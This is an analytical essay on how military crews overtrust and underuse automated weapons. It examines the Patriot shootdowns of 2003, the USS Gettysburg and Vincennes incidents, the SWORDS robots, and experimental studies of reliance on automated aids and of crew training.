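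Crews facing a drone swarm may have no time to spare. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports on a September conference panel where Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, said that airmen must trust their systems because threats now leave them only seconds. He wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them only to start it and then stay outside it. He said trust in his company's directed-energy weapons rests on "physics fact". Physics can establish that a beam will bring down a drone, but trusting the software to pick an enemy drone rather than a friendly one requires other evidence.

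In the West Point experiment, the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice comes from rounds in which they could see the evidence for themselves. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice. A commander who has a ranked list but can't see the underlying pictures is in a position more like that of a cadet in the harder rounds. Her staff would need to give her at least one source that the software didn't use, and mark any entries that lack one.

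The evidence is mixed on whether skill helps people resist wrong advice. Cadets were better than the public both at recognising aircraft and at resisting wrong advice, but practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for other differences. In the third sprint, about half of the human planners' own plans weren't viable, so they might also miss flaws in a machine's plan. But checking may be easier than planning, since an officer who would struggle to route 12 aircraft can still work out whether one of them will run out of fuel.

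Freedom to refuse has the least evidence behind it. Nobody in the aircraft test had a superior waiting for an answer or had to explain a refusal afterwards. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the mistake would be the organisation's rather than that of the person who approved the output. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Those rules could protect an officer who refuses, or make refusal so difficult that approval becomes a formality.

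## Overtrust: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had authority to overrule the system, but the Army had trained them to trust it. Investigators have since published a good deal about both shootdowns, but they disagree on some facts and on the main cause.

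### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. Software classifies each object the radar detects, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The crew in the van are supposed to check that label against outside information and their rules of engagement.

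Hawley explains that Patriot keeps an operator in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, where the battery fires unless someone stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. But automatic mode had few points at which a crew could influence how the software ran an engagement.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers much lower and busier airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that Patriot's software could not handle unusual or ambiguous tracks reliably enough for conventional air defence. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles.

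### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts its loss at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, which is why accounts differ on the date.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display marked a track as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically answers. They got no answer, the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed them to fire at one in self-defence, so they fired. The track was actually the Tornado, which had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

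The Royal Air Force inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Four of them explain why nothing corrected the mistake:

- The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. It passed a test before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission.
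- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

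The investigators suspected that poor communications also made the codes harder to get, so the missing equipment may have deprived the crew of two safeguards.

Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The inquiry says about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing. With a minute, the crew might have called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds it could do little more than read the symbol.

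If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But they could not know that, and if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, it might have destroyed the radar and killed them while they waited.

Neither the inquiry nor Hawley says which mode the battery was in. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol during the war as largely automatic, but the inquiry says the crew launched the missile. If the inquiry is right, the crew acted on the system's wrong label rather than failing to stop a machine about to fire by itself.

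### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. Hawley reports that batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the batteries stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No shot | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No shot | Fires unless an operator stops it |

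While the launchers were on standby, both modes had the same result, so it was easy to forget which one a battery was in. The results differed again as soon as someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The steps below combine Hawley's account with the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

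1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.
3. The matching reports made the operators at all three places more confident.
4. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare.
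5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
6. As the interceptor neared its target, its own seeker looked for a ballistic missile. There was none, and it found White's jet.

The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage of the summary saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and that it then fired two missiles. The passage also says that soldiers broke the procedures for reaching that status. This wording fits Hawley's account of an order that had an unintended effect.

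The summary says that the batteries mistook the jet for a missile, while Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, offers an explanation that could reconcile the two accounts. It says that Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had created the error together.

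An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not end the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. US Central Command, which ran the war, was not bound by the board's recommendation and later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Eleven engagements

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley describes the two losses as two of 11 ballistic missile engagements. His earlier 2007 report and 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone*, instead count nine ballistic missile engagements and two aircraft. The figure of 11 must be a mistake, because the Defense Science Board also counts nine missiles. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

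Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents, including one in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The attack injured nobody. The Patriot did not fire, so this was not a Patriot engagement, but it shows that some pilots had come to regard friendly batteries as a threat.

Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, or 18%, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 of the coalition's roughly 41,000 sorties. The rate per engagement matters more to a crew deciding whether to believe a "missile" label, and the rate per sortie matters more to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly home.

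### Operator error or machine error

Operator error does not adequately explain the Tornado's loss, because the crew followed their training and their rules when they fired at the friendly aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence. Another crew with the same training, seeing the same symbol and getting no IFF reply, would probably have fired too, so replacing this crew would not have made the next Tornado safer.

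"Machine error" is also an inadequate explanation, because Patriot's software applied the criteria that people had programmed into it. The Tornado's IFF did fail, and the British inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, so other aircraft must have failed to reply and still landed safely. An aircraft that did not reply was in serious danger only if it also looked like a missile to an isolated crew who had learned to fire early. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

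In the second shootdown, the radars reported a missile that did not exist, but the launchers could not fire until a person made them ready. The order to make them ready would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. White would probably have survived if either the false track or the misunderstanding about the mode had been absent. An investigator who identifies only one of these causes will leave the other uncorrected.

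### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley traces the overtrust to the 1991 war, after which the Army was very pleased with Patriot and its automatic mode. The Army's confidence may have had little basis. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80%, but according to NBC News Clone, Congress's auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. Crews had heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot had shot one down, which was easy to take as evidence that none would.

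The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley's 2007 report describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British inquiry likewise found that crews learned to trust the system, and that their training focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include this finding. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills". A crew could pass by completing each step correctly and on time, without having to ask whether the track was plausibly a missile. They would then feel ready for combat although they had never practised questioning the machine's classifications.

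General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for a study because he thought the operators had lacked vigilance. Hawley's team answered that people cannot be as vigilant as he expected. An operator who watches a reliable system for hours will find it hard to stay alert, and then has only seconds to work out what is happening and decide whether to intervene. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

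The team placed more blame on what it called undisciplined automation, which is essentially what Parasuraman and Riley mean by abuse. Designers had automated what they could and left the crew to catch the software's errors. Nobody had tested whether crews could do this.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of problems with the human side of automated air defence. He also argued with the people developing the system and its training, without success. After the shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

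The story is impressive, but it comes from Hawley himself, and the paper was not published until 2005. He also says that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often. A commander could have learned from such a warning that automatic mode needed better-trained crews than he had, but not that a Tornado would be shot down on 22 March.

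### Ding's account

Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon developed it by the "waterfall" method, in which a project moves in sequence from requirements to design, coding, testing and use. Soldiers can comment mainly at the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this method produces confusing controls, leaves dangerous situations undiscovered and makes known faults hard to fix.

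His clearest Patriot example comes from 1991, when a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The software's timing lost precision if the computer ran for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not prioritize it because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without a restart. Developers who knew how crews used Patriot in the field might have released the fix sooner.

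Ding contrasts his theory with two older ones. In the first, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. In the second, some organisations can prevent them through experience and a strong safety culture. He admits that the false missile track fits the first theory best, because it came from an unexpected interaction between radars. He thinks better crews would not have helped much, since they would still have had little time or information.

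That last point is stronger for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado really had a minute, people who knew that a landing aircraft could look like a missile might have waited or asked their neighbours. The F/A-18 shootdown depended more on design. A control that turns "get ready" into "fire" will eventually lead even a well-trained officer to fire by mistake, whereas a request for confirmation could have stopped the shot.

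Hawley and Ding agree about much of this. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work, and Hawley himself complains of an "irreversible waterfall" in the way the Pentagon buys systems. They differ over where the most effective remedy lies, and the evidence so far does not settle that:

- Tests had revealed misclassified tracks before the war. Ding can say that the development process kept developers from fixing the software, and Hawley that the Army should have warned the crews.
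- The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that it had only one flight simulator for its pre-war tests, so it could test only one battery at a time. Such a test could not reveal a fault that needed two radars. This supports Ding's emphasis on what happened before the war, but more simulators might have helped as much as earlier advice from soldiers.
- When the Army later tested new software meant to correct the problems of 2003, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. That suggests software changes were not enough. But the crews had again trained poorly, and the Army had bought the software in much the same way, so both men can claim the result.

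A simulator experiment could separate the two explanations. Testers would show four groups of crews the same 100 friendly flights that resemble missiles. Two groups would use the 2003 software and two a version that soldiers had helped design from the start. Within each pair, one group would have the 2003 training and the other much longer and more varied training.

Suppose the crews with the old software and old training fire on 20 of the 100 flights. If better training alone cuts this to 5 and better software alone cuts it only to 15, the results favour Hawley's explanation. If those two results are swapped, they favour Ding's. If neither change helps much alone but the two together cut the number to 2, the Army would have to pay for both.

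Design records would also help. For the US Navy's Aegis combat system, Ding quotes an engineer who remembered screaming at his boss that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Comparable evidence for Patriot would be a soldier's early warning about misclassified aircraft, followed by a decision that it was too late to change the design. Ding quotes Hawley's complaint that an insect landing on an early Patriot control panel could change the settings, but this flaw did not cause either shootdown.

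### Losing the authority to fire

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. There was often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrived, so the decision, Hawley says, effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign, and fortunately they faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements.

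The restriction protected aircraft by giving up most of a defence that had just dealt with nine missiles. It was also a poor match for the second accident. A rule about who may order a shot cannot reliably stop a shot that nobody meant to order. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement while the launchers stay ready. That deals directly with the mistake the tactical director made. (Hawley also proposed changes to crew training.)

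### The Red Sea, December 2024

Two decades later, the US Navy also mistook its own aircraft for a missile. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

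TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found that the captain decided to shoot, and that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Gettysburg carries Aegis, which is highly automated, but the investigation does not describe the shootdown as another case of trusting a machine that chose the wrong target.

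Much of that information was not reaching him. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had been breaking down intermittently. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift that took over in the combat centre while the jets were returning did not know about the IFF fault. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown".

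The investigation partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and IFF were working. The crew overtrusted identification equipment, not software that picks targets. An aircraft's failure to answer IFF is a reason for suspicion when the system works, but if the ship's own equipment is broken, it receives no reply from friends or enemies. Advice to trust automation less would have been too vague to help this crew, who needed to know which piece of equipment had failed.

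The official summary from the U.S. Department of War cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the carrier group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. As with Patriot, human failings explain only part of what happened.

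The problem continued after people suspected a mistake. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the watch captain still had not ordered a cease-fire.

### Kuwait, March 2026

In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the incident to AI in its title and argues that it is hard to blame the fog of war when leading militaries have billion-dollar technology. The Red Sea shootdown is a good counterexample, because Gettysburg had such technology and faults in it caused much of the confusion.

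If a pilot fired, the case is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Automation could still have contributed, for example if a ground system wrongly labelled the F-15Es as hostile and a controller passed the label on. The three losses may also not have been three separate errors, since one false belief about who was in the area could account for all of them. To judge whether the pilot trusted a machine too much, investigators would need to know what his displays showed, whether the F-15Es answered his IFF, what his controllers told him and whether he could have identified the jets by eye.

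## Disuse: crews that ignore, override or switch off the machine

The Patriot shootdowns left wreckage, radar data and bereaved families, so investigators had to explain them. A unit that leaves a useful machine in its crate seldom has to explain why. Suppose an armed robot would save ten soldiers for every one it killed by mistake. The one death would lead to an inquiry if a commander sent the robot out, but if he left it in the crate, his unit would record the ten deaths as enemy action.

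Documenting a case of disuse requires working out what the machine would have done, and a machine that is switched off doesn't record this. Most of the good evidence therefore comes from laboratories, where the experimenter knows the right answer on every trial.

### Searching for a camouflaged soldier

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. A software aid called a contrast detector also classified each photograph as containing a soldier or not.

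In one experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more likely to misuse the detector than to disuse it.

Disuse can cause more mistakes than misuse even when it is less likely on each trial, because a good detector gives far more right advice than wrong. Over 200 photographs, a 90% accurate detector is right 180 times and wrong 20 times. At the students' average error rates, a student would accept about 5 of the wrong answers and reject about 23 of the right ones, and so make more mistakes than the detector would alone. With a 60% accurate detector, she would accept about 22 wrong answers and reject about 16 right ones. These counts are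 rough because they apply the same two averages to every group.

In other experiments, students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% chose their own answers even though the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

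Dzindolet and colleagues think the order matters because people who see advice first may use it as a shortcut. But the experiments also measured different things. The first counted errors on each photograph, while the others asked for one all-or-nothing choice with little money at stake. If a student was wrong on 20% of trials and the detector on 10%, choosing herself over the detector would cost her an average of 50 cents. She might accept that loss to be judged on her own work, but choose differently if her life were at stake. In one of these experiments, only 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the detector less than themselves.

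*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three later studies of the same task that looked at trust more directly. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Some researchers attribute this to an expectation that automation will be perfect, which means an obvious mistake greatly reduces people's trust.

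Students regained trust in the aid when they learned why it might make mistakes, and they relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. This may be because knowing the reason for an error makes it seem understandable without showing how common it is. A soldier who learns that shadows can cause a detector to make mistakes still doesn't know whether this happens once a day or once a minute.

### Disclosing how reliable an aid is

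Canadian researchers tested what happens when people learn how often the aid is right. Their experiments simulated the device described earlier, which labels people "friendly" or "unknown" and works much like an aircraft's IFF. A laser on the soldier's weapon queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet, so a friend whose transponder is broken also shows up as "unknown" (Bryant, 2009, *Combat Identification (15au)*).

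In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people identify targets with and without an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and half the participants were told each time how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance by how much the aid changed a person's readiness to shoot.

An example shows how this works. Let s be the share of "unknown" targets that are enemies, and assume that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad. A soldier should then fire if

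(chance that an enemy would look like this) / (chance that a friend would look like this) > (1 − s) / s

If half of all targets are enemies, a soldier without the device should use a threshold of 1, which means going by appearance alone. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, his threshold should fall to 0.25 when he sees that reply. If it stays near 1, he is disusing the device, and if it falls to 0.05, he is relying on it too much. (If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, both correct thresholds are four times as high.)

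People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who didn't. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. These results give some support to the advice to tell soldiers how reliable an aid is, though each group had only 12 people.

The explanation is less certain. Participants' trust in the aid correlated with both how reliable they believed it was and how much they relied on it, but their belief in its reliability did not correlate with their reliance on it. Bryant takes this as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust, but with only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a direct link.

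In a second experiment, changing how people activated the aid and how it displayed its answer affected their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. A third experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer and reliability instead of showing them separately.

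As with the missile classifier, the right figure changes with the base rate. If the enemy leaves and civilians without transponders fill the street, a soldier who still believes the old figure would be more likely to shoot a civilian than one who ignored the device.

### The Vincennes

A crew can also act against a machine's correct data without meaning to. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

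The official inquiry found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, and early coverage such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators were blamed. Nobody was punished, however, and a memorandum published with Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, withdrew an administrative censure. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the mistakes were not negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he also announced changes to the displays that showed approaching targets, which suggests that he did not think the operators were the only problem.

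Ding discusses several explanations for the false reports in *Machine Failing*:

- The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit.
- They mistook the airliner's falling range for its altitude. An airliner approaching at six miles a minute goes from 20 miles away to 14 in one minute, and someone who reads those figures as thousands of feet will see a steep dive.
- They were looking at another aircraft. The airliner's track number, 4474, may have changed automatically to 4131. When the crew asked about 4474 moments later, Aegis may already have given that number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier.

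Some experimental evidence supports the first explanation. In a Canadian simulation that Bryant describes, 28 reservists decided whether to shoot people they met on patrol. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they mistook slightly more friends and civilians for enemies, though the effect was marginal.

If the third explanation is right, the phrase "accurate data" is misleading, because Aegis gave correct figures for a different aircraft from the one the crew were asking about. In that case the crew were not overriding the machine, because they believed that its data supported them. A warning that the number had changed might have prevented the mistake.

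The display also lacked an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes with a calculator. The engineer who had shouted at his boss about this told Ding that the managers had some valid objections. Screen space was limited, more information might overload operators, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. His boss also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

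An indicator would have helped an operator who had the right track and looked at it. It would not have corrected a wrong track number, and it might not have persuaded someone who was sure of an attack. It also would not have helped the tactical officer who, according to a colleague quoted in Newsweek, was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. This is a clear case of disuse, although there is no evidence that the notes caused the false reports. The display probably made the mistake more likely, and the crew's expectations made it harder to correct.

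### Armed robots behind sandbags

In the summer of 2007, the US Army sent three robots called SWORDS to Iraq, the first armed ground robots on a battlefield. Each carried a light machine gun that a soldier controlled from a terminal. Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders worried about safety, so commanders kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags instead of letting them patrol. Robert Quinn, an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod if the robots were going to stay in place.

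Kevin Fahey, who managed the Army's ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that a robot's turret had moved without a command. No gun had fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He said the Army had rushed the robot's development to meet an urgent request and had not engineered it thoroughly. He feared that one serious accident could keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

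Popular Mechanics wrote that the Army had "yanked" the robots, and bloggers made the story much bigger. The magazine then issued a clarification, which *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* (opswarfare, 2008) reproduces. Fahey had not said whether the movement happened before or after the robots reached Iraq. The robots had never fired at a hostile target. In *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq*, a company spokeswoman told Gizmodo that there had been only three uncommanded movements. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill.

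These were ordinary mechanical faults in a remote-controlled machine, so the case provides little evidence about soldiers' trust in autonomy. It does show how refusing to use a machine can prevent soldiers from ever learning to trust it. Quinn, who had robots to sell, described a real problem in which the Army needed tactics before it would use the robots but needed more robots to develop the tactics.

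The restriction also addressed the faults only partly, since sandbags can stop a robot from sliding down a hill but can't stop its turret from turning. A fixed position does let a unit keep its own people out of the gun's way, which is much harder on patrol. Whether the commanders were too cautious depends on how long the robots had run between faults. Three movements in 30 hours would be alarming, but three in 30,000 hours might be acceptable after repairs.

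### Causes and their signs

Logs and interviews can help to distinguish between the main causes of disuse.

| Cause | What the crew does | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Ignores or silences the warning | Responses get slower after a run of false alarms |
| One early failure | Stops using the machine | Use drops on one date and doesn't recover, while newcomers use it normally |
| Loss of control | Takes its advice but disables functions that act alone | Use rises when the crew can refuse or cancel an action |
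| Effort of switching on | Works by hand when busy | The crew praise the machine but use it mainly on long, quiet tasks |
| Fear of blame | Uses it only when mistakes have no consequences | Use is high in simulators and low when someone will review the decision |

The F-16 pilots who switched off ground warnings that came too early are a clear example of the first cause. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research in which this "cry wolf" effect was smaller when people were told how trustworthy an alarm was. That is useful if the alarm is trustworthy, but describing an unreliable alarm the same way will encourage misuse.

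Loss of control may explain why forced handovers reduced trust in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues. A crew that objects to losing control could be quite satisfied with the machine's accuracy, so making the machine more accurate would not help much.

Disuse can be sensible when a machine takes effort to switch on. If a targeting aid takes 20 seconds to set up and saves 5 seconds per target, it saves time only when there are more than four targets. Crews may also leave a machine off out of habit, which can look much the same in a log. In experiments by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated orange-juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could easily switch each part between manual and automatic control. They rarely changed their initial choice during a session, even after something failed. To separate effort from habit, testers could start some crews with the machine already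 on. If those crews leave it on and the others leave it off, habit is probably the reason.

Fear of blame is the hardest cause of disuse to document, because few officers will admit to it. It also affects people above the crew. Fahey's worry about losing 10 to 20 years was reasonable for a programme manager, but it gave him a reason to avoid risks that a platoon under fire might have accepted.

### When refusal is the right decision

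There is good reason to call refusal a fault when the crew have evidence that the machine performs better than they do. The students who chose their own answers had seen scores showing that the machine did better. A pilot makes a similar mistake, with much more at stake, when she silences a reliable warning because she thinks good pilots don't need one.

A crew with a new machine seldom has such evidence, and even one failure can then justify a large loss of trust. Suppose the crew thinks the machine is equally likely to be a good one, which fails once in 100 uses, or a bad one, which fails once in five. If it fails on its first use, the chance that it is good drops from 50% to about 5%. A crew that loses trust this sharply has drawn the right conclusion from what it knows, though it may seem to be overreacting.

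If tests had already convinced the crew that the chance was 95%, the same failure would lower their estimate only to about 49%. Test results can therefore limit how much trust a crew loses in a good machine that happens to fail on its first day, provided the crew have seen the results and the tests resembled the mission.

The first crew would need to see about 15 successful uses in a row for its estimate to rise back above 50%, and it will see none if it switches the machine off. Disuse removes the evidence that could correct it, whereas overtrust tends to produce failures that reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to let a crew see what a distrusted machine would have done, for instance by running it in the background without acting on its output. It does not justify making the crew rely on the machine before it has regained the crew's trust.

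Crews also have reason to refuse brittle machines, which work well on ordinary cases but fail on unusual ones. A high average score can hide this danger. In *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley predicted that armed robots would cause more accidents than politicians or commanders would tolerate. Surprised leaders would then impose rules that took the robots out of the fight, much as the Air Force had done with Patriot in 2003. If he is right, a crew that refuses a brittle machine early may prevent an accident that would get it banned everywhere.

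Hawley also reported that the Army was slowly backing away from Patriot's fully automatic mode after 25 years of experience. This caution looks like well-calibrated trust against aircraft, since crews often have time to check a track, but it could be disuse against a salvo of ballistic missiles, which may leave no time to check.

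## Training crews and setting rules for reliance

A unit that receives a brittle machine usually can't redesign it, but it can decide how its crews train and when they let the machine act alone. Hawley sets three requirements for using highly automated weapons prudently:

- Accept that the machine is fallible. Crews should build trust in steps, through experience, and learn which situations call for extra checking.
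- Develop expertise over a long time, with hands-on practice on "tough cases" that stretch a crew's understanding of how the machine works.
- Develop the machine together with its users, so that designers can still change it when users find a problem.

A unit has little say over development, which is mostly finished by the time the machine arrives. But Hawley expects any newly automated system to go through a debugging period, when crews discover what it can really do and often find their own way of using it. If they record what they learn and send it to the developers, they can at least influence the next version.

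### Can anyone supervise reliably?

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put similar incidents into training and taught operators how to query the system about a track's label. Hawley thinks these changes only partly fixed the problem. Training did not get much longer, and routine personnel moves still took operators out of the job before they were proficient.

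In tests of later software, crews repeated the old mistakes, especially when something unexpected happened. They may have learned to recognise the 2003 incidents without learning how to question a label. A crew that has practised on five friendly jets descending to land may recognise a sixth but still misidentify a friendly drone. Training should therefore include a variety of hard cases, and units should test crews on cases they have never seen.

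Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. He considers it unreasonable to expect them to supervise reliably, given how hard it is to stay vigilant. He adds that simulators help less than people hope, because the extreme situations that most need human skill are also the hardest to train for.

Other research supports his doubt. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies in which people could not keep up efficient attention for hours. It also notes that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

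Training alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a unit should also change operators' jobs. It can shorten watches, give operators active tasks and avoid relying on a bored person as the only safeguard. But Hawley doesn't want crews to approve every shot, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm them.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It finds that the two systems offer similar automation but that the services use it differently.

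| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand or automatically | By hand, or with any combination of three automatic functions: querying IFF in a chosen area, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
| Engaging with approval | The system ranks threats and the crew engages them | The system flags threats and the crew engages them |
| Engaging automatically | It fires at threats that meet set criteria unless someone stops it | The same |
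| Doctrine | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The Navy prefers human decisions, and several sailors help identify a track |
| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that equipment fails, and stress on the sailors' own responsibility |

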